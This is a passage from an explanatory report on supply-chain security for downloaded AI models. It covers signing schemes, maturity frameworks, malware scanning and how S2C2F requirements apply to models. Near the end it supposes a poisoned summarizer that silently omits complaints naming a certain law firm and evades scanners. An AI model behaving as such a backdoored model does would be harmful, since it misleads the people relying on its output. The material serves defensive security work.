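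Hugging Face already let uploaders sign models with GPG keys, a long-established method of cryptographic signing, but few did. In their white paper, Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that managing the keys was too much trouble and that signing slowed down uploads. They favour Sigstore, a newer system that doesn't require publishers to manage long-lived keys.

Provenance requires a record of how the creator trained the model, but training is often a series of ad hoc steps that no central configuration records, according to Google Cloud's summary of the white paper. The tools for storing and changing datasets are also less mature than those for code. Chaudhuri and colleagues leave the quality of a model's behaviour to future papers, so a model could have everything they recommend and still work badly.

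Most of these controls also depend on the publisher. The white paper advises users to verify that a model comes unaltered from a producer they expect and trust. The insurer can do this only if the publisher signed the model, and it first has to decide which publishers to trust.

### SAIF 2.0 and the move to CoSAI

In October 2025 Google announced SAIF 2.0 in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. The revision, which concerns agents, adds a map of their risks and three principles: agents should have well-defined human controllers, their powers should be carefully limited, and people should be able to observe their actions and planning. These principles could reduce the damage if the insurer's model were malicious, especially if it had access to the claims system, but they don't help anyone decide whether to download the model. Google still listed the original six elements on its safety site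 in August 2026.

Google has also donated data from SAIF to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open. CoSAI reported the donation on September 16, 2025, published the data as the CoSAI Risk Map and promised to keep updating it (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025). Google describes itself as a co-founder of CoSAI and lists Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic among the other founding members.

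The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has since archived the questionnaire it received, which had two roles, creator and consumer, and replaced it with a "persona explorer", according to a mirrored copy of its *Risk Map* repository from June 2026. CoSAI's *Operationalizing the CoSAI Risk Map (CoSAI-RM)* introduces a four-phase method for using the map, which starts with a risk assessment for each role and ends with building the checks into software development. The phases appear to be steps in a project rather than grades. CoSAI has levels for signing models, but they belong to a separate framework.

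### Is CoSAI's criticism of SAIF fair?

Three months before the donation, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) had criticized SAIF in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025). The paper considered SAIF alongside MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, and Microsoft's AI Security Bug Bar, a classification of AI security flaws. It concluded that such frameworks concentrate on threats to models already in use and pay too little attention to provenance, cryptographic integrity checks and pretrained models from untrusted sources.

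Google co-founded CoSAI, so rivalry probably doesn't explain this verdict. But CoSAI had a reason to find a gap, because its paper was meant to fill one. CoSAI also gave little evidence for the verdict. According to its summary, the paper evaluates each framework's strengths and weaknesses, but the comparison is less than a page long and does not go through SAIF's controls. It ends by referring readers to further material at "[PROVIDE REFERENCE TO REPOSITORY OF ARTIFACTS]", an unfilled placeholder.

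The complaint about models already in use doesn't fit SAIF well. Half of the SAIF map covers how creators develop models, and a few lines before the complaint, CoSAI itself credits SAIF with emphasizing development practices.

Whether SAIF covers provenance depends on what counts as part of it. Google's risk, control and questionnaire pages never use the word, so someone who filled in the questionnaire and followed its recommendations could miss the subject entirely. However, the white paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues is largely about provenance, and it came out more than a year before CoSAI's criticism.

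CoSAI is partly right about integrity checks. SAIF has a question and a control on integrity, but its Controls page does not explain how to verify a file. CoSAI gives more definite advice, which is to sign models cryptographically and have training pipelines verify pretrained models before using them. It also recommends profiling, which means recording the system functions that a model's software normally calls so that an unexpected network connection stands out.

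The criticism is strongest for models from untrusted sources. SAIF's definition of model source tampering covers supply chain attacks on weights, but none of its 24 controls is about choosing a source or examining a model before using it. When Google writes about the supply chain, it often means training data. Google Cloud advises organizations to shift their focus from protecting the model to "sanitizing the supply chain", but the measures it then describes mainly concern data, and the insurer's engineer has no training data to sanitize.

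Google has since addressed part of this outside the main framework. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a later SAIF white paper by Grzelak, Olive and Pande that cites CoSAI's, warns against downloading models from untrusted sources in formats that can run code, and suggests safetensors instead. It also recommends running models in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. CoSAI's paper goes further and calls for strict policies against unsafe formats such as pickle. Either warning would help the insurer's engineer, who would not see one while filling in Google's questionnaire.

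## Which other frameworks set levels for models?

SAIF has no levels, but CoSAI, which received SAIF's risk data, published a three-level scheme in September 2025. That scheme, *Signing ML Artifacts*, covers only model signing. Schemes from OWASP, academic researchers and industry bodies usually cover a whole organization or a whole AI system, and outside models are a small part of them.

### What a signer can claim

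CoSAI wants publishers to make signed claims about what users can't inspect for themselves. The user decides whether to trust the signer, checks the signature and, if it is valid, believes the claim. If the claim later proves false, the user trusts that signer less.

An integrity claim gives the model's digest, and a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. For the insurer's letter summarizer, a provenance claim might list the datasets and the older model that the publisher started from. A property claim describes a quality of the model, such as its benchmark score. Software publishers commonly make the first two claims, and CoSAI added property claims because a model's behaviour is hard to work out from its files.

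Parties other than the publisher can also sign claims about a model. For instance, a testing laboratory could sign its own benchmark results, and the insurer might reasonably prefer those to the publisher's scores, since the publisher has an interest in good results.

### How a publisher signs a model

If the publisher signed each of a model's files separately, users would have to collect and check many signatures, and the files could drift out of step with one another. CoSAI recommends a single signed list of all the files, called a manifest:

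1. The publisher computes a hash, or digest, of each file. One hash can cover the whole of a small model, while software can split the files of a very large one into portions and hash them in parallel.
2. The software arranges the names and hashes in a standard form. If the files are f₁ to fₙ and H is the hash function, the manifest contains the pairs (name₁, H(f₁)) to (nameₙ, H(fₙ)). The software can also compute a root hash, a single digest that identifies the whole model in other documents.
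3. The publisher signs the manifest and releases the signature as a separate file, which works for any model format.

On June 25, 2025, OpenSSF (2025) turned this approach into a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which CoSAI recommends. CoSAI also considered existing formats such as SPDX, which is widely used for SBOMs, but found they did more than model signing requires.

NVIDIA explains that a publisher traditionally signs a model with a private key, and users check the signature with a public certificate. Anyone who steals the key can sign malicious models with it. Sigstore reduces this danger by using short-lived certificates. It also records each signing in a public log, so anyone can check a signature against it, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. OMS supports both methods.

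CoSAI advises publishers to sign a model as early as possible. If they wait until publication, an insider could alter the model after training, and the signature would cover the altered version. CoSAI suggests one attestation at the end of training and another at publication.

### How a user checks the signature

The insurer needs a policy before it can check anything, because a signature is useful only if someone has decided which signers to accept. CoSAI's procedure for users then runs as follows:

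1. Check that the signer is one the policy accepts.
2. Check the signature on the manifest and read the expected hashes from it.
3. Compute the hashes of the files on disk and compare them with the expected ones.
4. Check any other signed claims against the policy, along with rules that have nothing to do with signatures, such as a ban on pickle files.

CoSAI wants users to check a model's signature right after downloading it and ideally again just before the software loads it, since someone could alter the stored copy in the meantime. It also wants model hubs to check signatures, though it admits that this adds little for users who check for themselves.

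Hubs often offer the same model in several formats. If the insurer uses only the safetensors files, the separate hashes let it check those and ignore the rest. But if an attacker adds a Python file that isn't in the manifest, a program that checks only the listed files will miss it. CoSAI mentions that a hub could reject unlisted files, and the insurer should reject them too.

### What a valid signature proves

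A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or certificate signed exactly these files, whether the insurer got them from the hub or from a colleague's disk.

CoSAI goes further and claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model. This is true only for users who require a signature. A compromised hub could alter a model and remove its signature, and a user who accepts unsigned models would not notice. The hub could also offer an old version with a known flaw and a valid signature.

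The signature doesn't prove that the model is safe. The AI security company HiddenLayer points out that malicious code in the SolarWinds attack went undetected for months partly because it carried a valid digital certificate. CoSAI cites the same attack as a case of leaked signing keys. Either way, checking the signature would not have exposed the malware. HiddenLayer recommends scanning a model as well as signing it. A scan looks for malicious content at one moment, and the signature then shows that the model in use is the one that was scanned.

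A signature also doesn't show that the insurer chose the right publisher. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025) warns that attackers may take over a supplier's account on a model hub or create a lookalike. A policy that lists accepted signers should stop the lookalike, but it won't stop an attacker who has also gained control of the real publisher's means of signing.

OWASP also warns about LoRA adapters, small sets of extra layers that users attach to a model to change what it does. A malicious adapter can compromise a sound model. If the insurer verifies the base model's signature and then attaches an unsigned adapter from someone else, the signature covers only part of what the insurer runs.

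Signed claims can also be false. CoSAI says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and that publishers still have to test. But it also says that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which seems wrong, because a publisher that signs a model containing a backdoor will find it harder to deny having released it.

### CoSAI's three levels of signing

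At Level 1, "Basic Artifact Integrity", the signature ties the model's contents to its creator and treats the model as a closed box. For the summarizer, the signature would show who released the files and that they are unchanged.

Level 2, "Signature Chaining and Lineage", links a model to the models and other components it depends on. If the summarizer's publisher fine-tuned another company's model, the signatures would record that connection. If the original model turned out to be compromised, the insurer could find out that it was affected. If the insurer fine-tuned the summarizer on old letters, it would sign the result and extend the chain.

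Level 3 adds detailed signed records of how the creator developed the model, what properties it has and whether it complies with relevant rules. Software can apply an organization's policy to these records, for example by refusing any model whose publisher doesn't identify the training data.

CoSAI explains signing in detail but covers the levels in less than a page, with no checklist of requirements. It isn't clear who earns a level. The description of Level 1 is about creating a signature, and the summary in CoSAI's *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* doesn't mention users either. The insurer publishes no models, so on a strict reading it could check every signature it receives and still not reach Level 1. Counting checking as well as signing would be more sensible, but an assessor has to decide that without guidance from CoSAI. CoSAI also doesn't specify how many of an organization's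 models must meet a level before the organization can claim it.

A user's level also depends on what publishers supply. CoSAI expects a Level 3 organization to receive some models with only basic signatures, and advises it to fall back on weaker checks while keeping appropriate guarantees. It doesn't say whether the organization then stays at Level 3. Tools were another obstacle when the paper came out, because the OpenSSF library CoSAI recommends could sign a model but support for signed provenance was still planned. Level 1 was already practical for models from at least one large publisher, since NVIDIA reports in the same paper that it has signed every model published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025.

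### An early academic proposal

Two years before CoSAI's paper, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2023) proposed a Machine Learning Security Maturity Model in *MLSMM* for organizations that develop their own models. They took nine phases of development, such as data collection, training and monitoring, from earlier research and assigned security practices from MITRE's ATLAS to those phases. Each of the 19 practices has three levels modelled on OWASP's SAMM.

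An organization moves up mainly by making a practice more systematic. One practice is model hardening, which makes a model more resistant to attack, for instance by adding deliberately misleading examples to its training data. At Level 1 the organization does this ad hoc. At Level 2 it has a standard method for every model, and at Level 3 hardening is part of training from the start. Each organization chooses a target for each practice instead of aiming for a single grade.

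S2C2F's higher levels, by contrast, mostly introduce new tasks. An organization could harden its models perfectly under MLSMM without checking where any of its outside models came from. The MLSMM paper prints only two of the 19 practices, hardening and the use of several models together, and both belong to training. The insurer didn't train its summarizer, so it could do little about either.

Jedrzejewski and colleagues presented the scheme as a "Blue Sky idea" at a workshop. They had not yet written the questionnaire for determining an organization's levels or tested the scheme with companies, so it is better evidence of how researchers thought about the problem than of what works.

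### Ten frameworks in one list

S2C2F, SLSA and the NIST guidance contain many of the same tasks under different names. *Proactive Software Supply Chain Risk Management Framework (P-SSCRM)* (Williams, Migues and colleagues, 2025) merges ten such documents into a list of 73 tasks. It also draws on interviews and data from nine companies' programs for managing supply chain risk. Synopsys, a software company, paid for the work.

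The tasks fall into four groups: 23 on governance, 19 on the product, 23 on the development environment and 8 on deployment. They cover both the software an organization supplies and the software it gets from others. For example, one task is to give customers provenance for the organization's own software, and another is to check provenance for other people's. The assessment applies to the organization's whole program.

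P-SSCRM has no maturity levels. Williams and colleagues call it descriptive, meaning it records what organizations do without prescribing what they should do. An organization uses interview questions to identify which of the framework's tasks it already performs, then compares itself with its peers. They intend the framework to support scoring, but their document contains no scoring scale. An organization improves by taking on more tasks, in whatever order suits its risks.

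To merge the ten documents, Williams and colleagues treated two tasks as one only if they had the same meaning in both directions. They seem to have applied this rule loosely. Their list refers to 24 of S2C2F's 25 requirements and often puts several under one task:

| P-SSCRM task | S2C2F requirements it includes | Their levels in S2C2F |
|---|---|---|
| E.2.2, verify dependencies and environment | Integrity checks, provenance checks, SBOM validation | 2, 3 and 4 |
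| P.3.4, use vetted repositories | Local copies, vulnerability scans, malware scans and three others | 1 and 3 |
| P.5.2, update dependencies | Manual updates, automatic updates, warnings during code review | 1 and 2 |

The merged list is shorter, but it hides differences that S2C2F's levels show. A team that only compares digests and a team that traces every package to its source both perform part of E.2.2. An assessor who records "yes" for both loses that difference. OpenSSF's Scorecard tool can automatically detect only nine of the 73 tasks, so people have to supply most of the answers.

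None of the tasks is about trained models, and AI comes up only in a task on reviewing code, including code written by AI. E.2.2 calls for organizations to check the origin, digests and signatures of the components they download. These checks would make sense for the insurer's summarizer, but the insurer would have to decide for itself that a model counts as a component.

### OWASP's standard and its assessment

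OWASP has two schemes for grading AI security. One, the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS), sets out 191 requirements for an individual AI system in 12 chapters, including chapter 6, "Supply Chain Security for Models". As of August 2026, OWASP listed version 1.0 as the latest stable release, with 1.01 in preparation.

Each requirement has a level from 1 to 3. Level 1 is for every AI application, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle personal data or deal with customers, and most systems in production should reach at least this level. Level 3 is for cases such as critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI and regulated industries. An organization is supposed to choose a target level based on the system's risk, then meet the requirements for that level.

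The insurer's summarizer matches all three descriptions because it is an internal tool, it processes personal data in customers' letters, and insurance is a regulated industry. OWASP recommends choosing a level based on risk, so the insurer might choose Level 2 if the tool only produces summaries and Level 3 if the claims system acts on them.

AISVS is meant for both developers and buyers. OWASP suggests citing its requirements when evaluating suppliers and third-party models. Each requirement has an identifier that includes the version of the standard, so a contract can refer to the exact text. A companion wiki describes how to check each requirement and what evidence to collect. AISVS is therefore more suitable for a contract than CoSAI's levels, because both parties can refer to the same wording even if they disagree about what it means.

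OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA) grades the organization. Cycode, which sells software security tools, says in *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026) that AIMA came out in August 2025 and derives from SAMM. AIMA has eight domains, from responsible AI and privacy to operations, and each has three levels and two streams of activity, according to Cyber Compliance Watch's *OWASP AIMA*. Practices are ad hoc at Level 1 and continuously improved at Level 3. No domain is devoted to suppliers' models, and the closest seems to be "Implementation", which covers secure building and deployment.

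Organizations can apply AIMA through a short questionnaire or a detailed audit of evidence, according to Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment*. A customer who receives an AIMA grade should ask which method produced it.

OWASP released the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model in June 2026. Cycode describes it as a grid of nine tiers of AI use, from assistants built into purchased software to groups of cooperating agents, against five levels of governance. Some combinations carry a warning not to deploy the AI unless governance is at least Level 3. The grid ties the governance level an organization needs to how it uses AI, which a single scale of levels can't do.

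### Two schemes from May 2026

SANS, a security training organization, and the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, published maturity models for AI security in May 2026. Both use five levels to grade an organization's program.

The SANS self-assessment includes an item called "AI Supply Chain & Model Provenance". SANS advises organizations to give themselves no more than Stage 2 for anything they can't support with a document, policy or metric. The insurer's engineer may remember checking the summarizer's signature, but without a record the insurer should not score itself above Stage 2. S2C2F's assessment, which relies on interviews, has no such limit.

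CSA's model has 12 categories, one of which combines AI-supported software development with supply chain security. Cycode criticizes the model for putting the risks of using AI to write code into a single category. Because that category also covers supply chain security, a high level there may reveal little about outside models in particular. CSA provides a companion document that lists what an assessor should examine for each objective, and it warns against aiming for Level 5 in most categories. Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* calls version 1.0 a starting point that will change as AI does, so an organization that reports a CSA level should also state the version.

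### Checking a model's origin under each scheme

S2C2F and CoSAI's signing scheme both assign origin checks to particular levels, but their level numbers aren't comparable. CoSAI's scheme starts with a signature because the whole scheme is about signing, while S2C2F leaves signature and digest checks until Level 2. An organization could therefore be at CoSAI's Level 1 without knowing which models it runs, or at S2C2F's Level 1 without ever checking a signature.

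In the other schemes, the last column shows where a check on origin belongs.

| Scheme | Who or what it grades | Levels | Verifying a model's origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2C2F | Organizations that use open-source packages | 4 | Level 2 for a signature or digest, Level 3 for provenance |
| CoSAI's signing levels | Apparently both publishers and users, for their signing practices | 3 | Level 1 for the signer's identity, Level 2 for the models it derives from |
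| MLSMM | Organizations that develop models | 3 for each practice | Not part of either practice printed in the paper |
| P-SSCRM | An organization's program, as producer and user of software | None | Task E.2.2, written for software components |
| OWASP AISVS | One AI system, whether built or bought | 3 | Chapter 6, where each requirement has its own level |
| OWASP AIMA | The organization | 3 for each domain | Probably the "Implementation" domain |
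| SANS | The organization's AI security program | 5 | The item on model provenance, with a maximum of Stage 2 if there is no evidence |
| CSA | The organization's AI security program | 5 | The category that includes supply chain security |

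## Which S2C2F requirements carry over to models?

OpenSSF has not published a version of S2C2F for models. Contributors have started one, and a copy of their working document from April 2026 shows how far they had got. Shah, Parrella and Diglio, in *Extending S2C2F to AI Use Cases*, want to cover organizations that take open-source models or data from public registries such as Hugging Face. They describe four kinds of people the guidance would serve:

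- Data scientists train or fine-tune models. They want to check the integrity and provenance of the models and datasets they start from, and to create provenance for their own results.
- Owners of a company's model catalog want to admit only models that comply with company policy.
- Operators of applications want to check the integrity of code and models when they deploy them.
- End users want to verify provenance as they use the finished application.

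Most of the rest is blank, with only placeholder text under the headings for requirements and maturity levels. The contributors ask whether S2C2F's existing practices also apply to AI but don't answer. Their only scenario describes a data scientist who takes a model from Hugging Face, and it ends with an unresolved note, "(public model repository???)".

Applying S2C2F to all four roles would also extend it beyond its intended users, developers who take in components. A data scientist who creates provenance is doing a publisher's job, and an end user receives a product rather than a component.

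The work seems to have begun in 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / ossf/ai-ml-security issues and pull requests* shows that a request from Adrian Diglio, who leads S2C2F, for a shared description of the data scientist was still open in February 2025, about five months after he made it. Nobody appears to have revised the draft's short list of threats for some time. It uses the numbering of OWASP's 2023 list, in which LLM03 is training data poisoning, but OWASP has since given that number to the supply chain.

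There is little sign of later progress. OpenSSF listed no AI extension of S2C2F among its projects in June 2026, but small groups can form there without formal approval, so unlisted work may be continuing. A different working group handles OpenSSF's other work on models. According to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* (2026), that group has gained two subgroups, one on provenance over a model's lifecycle and one on GPU-based model integrity. *AI/ML Security Working Group*, OpenSSF's summary of the group's output, covers model signing and a white paper on machine learning pipelines and does not mention S2C2F.

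OpenSSF has not published an official version of S2C2F for models, so any grade for models depends on how the assessor interprets requirements written for packages. The table below is one such interpretation. Two assessors could grade the same company differently without either making a mistake, so assessors should state their interpretation alongside the grade.

A strict assessor might refuse to grade models at all. OpenSSF defines open-source software as software that people are free to use, study, share and modify. An open-weight model gives its users little to study, and its licence may restrict how they use it. But the specification's stated scope also includes any "component" or "binary" that developers bring into their work, and a weights file could count as either. Applying the framework seems more useful than refusing, because model users face some of the same threats, such as lookalike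 names.

### Fourteen requirements and their evidence

Fourteen of the 25 requirements keep a clear meaning for models. They mostly concern where a component came from, where the organization keeps it and who may use it. An assessor can establish these facts without understanding the model's weights. The other 11 depend on published vulnerabilities, source code or repairs, and carry over badly or not at all.

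The 14 requirements include four of the six at Level 1, five of the seven at Level 2, four of the six at Level 3 and one of the six at Level 4. OpenSSF does not specify what evidence an assessor needs, even for packages, so the last column lists suggested evidence that would be reasonable.

| Requirement | For a package | For a model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ING-1 (Level 1) | Use public registries that the organization trusts | Use model hubs that the organization trusts | A list of approved hubs that matches recent downloads |
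| ING-2 (Level 1) | Keep local copies in a repository manager | Keep local copies of all the model's files | A stored copy that runs without a connection to the hub |
| SCA-2 (Level 1) | Scan for licences | Identify the licences of the model and of the models it derives from | A licence record for each model, including its known ancestors |
| INV-1 (Level 1) | Keep an automated inventory of packages | Keep an automated inventory of models, their versions and the products that use them | A correct entry for a model that the assessor finds in use |
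| SCA-3 (Level 2) | Find packages that no longer receive updates | Find models that their publishers have retired, withdrawn or abandoned | A recorded status and a recent review date for each model |
| INV-2 (Level 2) | Have a plan for incidents with packages | Have a plan for withdrawing a model | A written plan that names a fallback and the people responsible |
| AUD-2 (Level 2) | Look for packages that bypassed the approved route | Look for models that did so | Results of a recent search of files and code |
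| AUD-3 (Level 2) | Check a signature or digest | Check a signature or digest for every file | A record of the check for the version in use |
| ENF-1 (Level 2) | Control which source and version the tools fetch | Control which hub, account and revision the tools fetch | Settings that identify an exact revision |
| ING-3 (Level 3) | Be able to block known malicious packages | Be able to block known malicious models | A test in which the company blocks a listed model |
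| SCA-4 (Level 3) | Scan for malware before use | Scan every file for malicious code before loading the model | A scan report that predates the first use and lists the files covered |
| AUD-1 (Level 3) | Trace the package to its source repository | Trace the model to its publisher and, where records exist, to its inputs | A record of the publisher, the revision and any signed provenance |
| ENF-2 (Level 3) | Make developers use a curated feed | Make developers use a catalog of approved models | A test in which a download from outside the catalog fails |
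| AUD-4 (Level 4) | Validate the publisher's SBOM | Validate the publisher's AIBOM | The AIBOM and the results of checking it |

The phrase "every file" appears in several rows because checking only the weights would miss any Python code in the download, and that code is the riskiest part.

### Where the easier requirements cause trouble

ING-1 is so easy to meet that it provides little assurance. The insurer's engineer meets it by downloading from Hugging Face, provided the insurer has decided to trust the site. OpenSSF includes the requirement because users benefit from a registry's built-in security, and Hugging Face does scan uploads. But members of the public can upload models there, so an insurer that trusts the site may still know almost nothing about a particular publisher. Requiring a list of approved publishers as well would make Level 1 stricter for models than for packages, because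 OpenSSF leaves that kind of selection to the curated feed at Level 3.

For ING-2, companies can often use a store they already have. OpenSSF gives JFrog Artifactory as an example of a package repository manager, and Palo Alto Networks' *Model Security Adds Support for Two New Model Sources* describes a scanner for models kept in Artifactory. The scanner also covers ordinary cloud storage, which is a borderline case for ING-2. A copy there would protect the insurer if the publisher deleted the summarizer, but OpenSSF wants the store to fetch components from outside and save a copy of everything that developers use. A folder that engineers fill by hand would lack any model they forgot to add.

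Inventories can miss models because tools that inventory packages typically read the files in which a project lists its dependencies, and a project may name its model only in a line of code or a setting. The insurer's inventory could therefore look complete but omit the summarizer. An assessor can test for this by choosing a product, finding out which model it runs and checking whether the inventory lists that model.

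The same problem affects AUD-2, the search for components that bypassed the approved route. OpenSSF's GitHub guide suggests searching for copyright notices that don't name the company, but weights are numbers and have no such notices. Searching for files in common model formats should work better, though it will miss a product that downloads its model at startup.

OpenSSF advises teams to base their incident plan, INV-2, on rolling back to an earlier version, but the summarizer may not have one. If the insurer has fine-tuned the summarizer on old letters, it also has to withdraw the fine-tuned copy, which contains most of the same weights under a different name. A realistic fallback for this model might be to have employees read the letters until the insurer finds a replacement.

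Deny lists exist for models. Cisco says that it analyses models as they arrive on Hugging Face and that its products can block downloads of those it considers compromised. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but ING-3 requires only the ability to block. Meeting ING-3 therefore shows only that a company can block a known file. Copies are harder to block, because a list of names or digests may no longer match a malicious model after someone uploads it again from another account, converts it to another format or fine-tunes it slightly.

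ENF-1 is partly about dependency confusion, in which an attacker gives a public package the same name as a company's internal one and the company's tools fetch the wrong one. According to OpenSSF's FAQ, the requirement also covers tools that fetch an unexpected version. This risk is probably more relevant to models, because a publisher can change a model's files without changing its name. If the insurer's settings give only the name, it may run a different version of the summarizer in June from the one it tested in March.

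AUD-3 accepts either a signature or a matching digest, so the insurer can meet it without signed models. The assessor should ask where the expected digest came from. If the hub supplied both the file and the digest, a match shows that the download arrived intact, but someone who had taken control of the hub could have changed both. OpenSSF wrote AUD-3 for components that enter a build, whereas the draft extension has operators check models at deployment. The later check suits models better because many products load their weights long after the build.

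### Licences inherited from other models

A package scanner looks for licence texts and notices among the source files. A model's licence is usually in a separate file or on its hub page, where the uploader states it. That statement is easy to read, but the uploader may not have had the right to make it.

Suppose a company releases a model under a licence that forbids its use in insurance decisions. A hobbyist fine-tunes the model to summarize letters and uploads the result under a permissive licence, perhaps without having read the original terms. An insurer then scans the summarizer, and the scanner detects only the permissive licence and reports no problem. But the summarizer still consists largely of the first company's weights, and that company could argue that its restriction applies. If other people had merged or fine-tuned the model several times, the insurer would have to check each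 step.

Packages pose a similar difficulty, because one package can include code from another under different terms. But the copied code is often recognizable, and a scanner can compare it with known projects. With a fine-tuned model, the insurer has to rely mainly on what the uploader says about its origin. Datasets may add their own conditions, and the publisher may not identify the datasets.

Under SCA-2, an organization need only scan for licences, so an assessor who follows the text closely could accept the uploader's statement. It would be better to require a record of the model's known ancestors and their licences, with "unknown" entered where the ancestry or licence can't be traced. Otherwise the insurer can pass by choosing the model whose uploader disclosed the least. The record should also identify the version, because a publisher may change the licence for a later release. OpenSSF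 gives the package node-ipc as an example.

Under a strict cumulative rule, one unclear licence could keep a company from reaching even the lowest level. An assessor can avoid this by grading whether the company looks for licences and acts on what it finds, and leaving the legal question to a lawyer.

### When has a model reached the end of its life?

OpenSSF says that organizations should not depend on software that no longer receives updates, because nobody will fix newly discovered flaws in it. According to its FAQ, SCA-3 covers both abandoned projects and individual versions that are no longer supported. The GitHub and GitLab guides suggest "inactivity for X years" as a sign of abandonment but don't give a value for X.

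Inactivity is a poor test for models. A publisher may upload the weights, consider the work finished and never change them. Someone who applied OpenSSF's rule literally could reject such a model the day after its release, even though it works exactly as before. But a publisher may also correct the description on a model's page for years without changing the weights, and an activity counter would make that model look well maintained.

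Three other signs seem more informative:

- The publisher has announced the model's retirement or recommended a successor.
- The publisher has removed the model or closed the account, so there is nobody to contact about a problem.
- The code that the model needs has lost support, which is an ordinary software problem that package tools can detect.

An old model may have none of these signs and still have no maintainer in practice. The insurer could email the publisher, but silence would prove little. For SCA-3, an assessor could reasonably accept a status for each model ("supported", "retired" or "unknown"), a review date and the name of someone at the company who decides whether to keep using it. This is weaker than SCA-3 for packages, which is supposed to keep unsupported components out, because it shows only that the company has noticed that support is missing.

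### What a malware scan covers

SCA-4, the malware scan, is the requirement people are most likely to overrate. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) describes the scanners that Hugging Face runs on uploads. These include a virus scanner, a tool that lists pickle imports, and tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog that look for threats specific to models.

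These scanners examine a file without running it and compare it with known signatures or rules about suspicious features, so they cover only the formats and tricks that their makers have written rules for. Digregorio and colleagues mention a flaw, disclosed in early 2025, that let code run from the supposedly safe `.keras` format. Hugging Face added Protect AI's detection rules for it, but other scanners on the site still missed it weeks later.

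Scanners also raise false alarms. Some flag harmless models because they contain Lambda layers, a Keras library feature that can hold custom code. A company therefore needs someone to decide what happens to flagged models. If engineers routinely override the scanner, the insurer could have very little protection even with a scan report for every model.

Digregorio and colleagues propose running the model and monitoring how it interacts with the computer. Their method, MOAT, separates loading the model, producing outputs (inference) and training into three phases. In each phase, a model normally interacts with the computer in a few predictable ways. MOAT records the model's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection, and flags any that do not belong in the current phase. It can therefore catch an attack that starts only during inference, after a check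 on loading would have finished.

The researchers tested their tool on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from an earlier dataset. They report no missed attacks and no false alarms, although their abstract more cautiously calls the false alarm rate "close-to-zero". The result is promising, but 31 attacks is a small number, and the researchers were evaluating their own tool. They plan to release their replication materials only after peer review.

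Even a perfect result would not cover the model's behaviour. Digregorio and colleagues limit their method to attacks on the computer and exclude those that change a model's predictions, such as poisoning its training data. If someone had trained the insurer's summarizer to leave out any complaint that mentions a certain law firm, the model would open no unexpected files and contact no other machine. It would produce a slightly wrong summary, which would look like normal operation to both kinds of scanner.

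An assessor can still legitimately mark SCA-4 as met, because OpenSSF's stated purpose for it is to keep malware out of the development environment. The assessor should describe the check as a scan for malicious code, since a customer who reads "the model passed its security scan" may assume the scan covered more.

The scan also has to cover more than the weights. Digregorio and colleagues point out that sharing only the weights makes loading less dangerous but shifts trust to the components that come separately, including custom layers and the code that prepares the input. A company that switches to safetensors and scans only the weights therefore doesn't fully meet SCA-4.

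Whether the hub's own scan should count is debatable. OpenSSF's interview question, "Do you scan OSS for malware prior to use?", suggests that the organization should do the scanning, but running the same scanner again adds little. It seems fair to accept the hub's result if the organization checks it for the exact revision before downloading and refuses files that have no result. Merely assuming that Hugging Face has scanned everything does not meet the requirement.

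### Provenance when publishers sign nothing

OpenSSF says the benefit of AUD-1, the provenance check, is that a company can trace a package back to a repository. This is valuable for a package because the repository contains the source code, which the company can compare with the package. A model's page on Hugging Face is often called a repository too, but it holds the finished weights. Tracing the summarizer back to that page shows where the insurer downloaded it, but not how the publisher made it.

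An assessor therefore has to choose how much AUD-1 demands:

| Reading | What the company must show | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | The hub, the publisher's account and the exact revision | Most companies with good records can pass |
| Middle | A signed statement from the publisher that identifies the model's main inputs | Only models from publishers that sign such statements can pass |
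| Strict | A complete record from the training data to the finished weights | Hardly any open-weight model can pass |

OpenSSF's text supports both a lenient and a strict reading of AUD-1. The benefit it lists for AUD-1 fits the lenient reading, but the practice to which AUD-1 belongs calls for a full chain of custody from the original source, which fits the strict one. The strict reading would make the level depend almost entirely on publishers, most of whom withhold their training data. Under the lenient reading, the insurer gets credit for something it may already have recorded under INV-1 and ENF-1.

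Signed statements may become more common, but signing is still at an early stage. In June 2026, OpenSSF listed its model signing project under "Sandbox", the earliest stage for OpenSSF projects. A grade that required signatures would mostly depend on which publishers a company uses.

The lenient reading therefore seems the fairest for now, provided that the assessor also records how many of the company's models have signed provenance, which a customer can't tell from the tick alone. If 2 of the insurer's 20 models have signed provenance, the insurer is relying on the names of the publishers' accounts to establish where the other 18 came from.

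CoSAI argues that when models are signed, letting users decide which signers to trust makes it easier for them to react to a problem in the supply chain. Users can react only if they know who signed each model, so the insurer should record the signer in its inventory. Otherwise, it could stop trusting a publisher but keep running that publisher's models.

### What an AIBOM can and cannot list

AUD-4 is the only one of the 14 requirements at Level 4. For packages, OpenSSF wants the user to check the SBOM's provenance data, dependency list and signature. An AIBOM can include all three, with details such as the model's name, version, digests and licence, the model it derives from, its training datasets and the libraries it needs.

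The insurer can verify some of these entries itself by computing the digests, checking the signature and comparing the listed libraries with the ones the model loads. Some file formats also include details such as the model's architecture, and software can compare these with the AIBOM.

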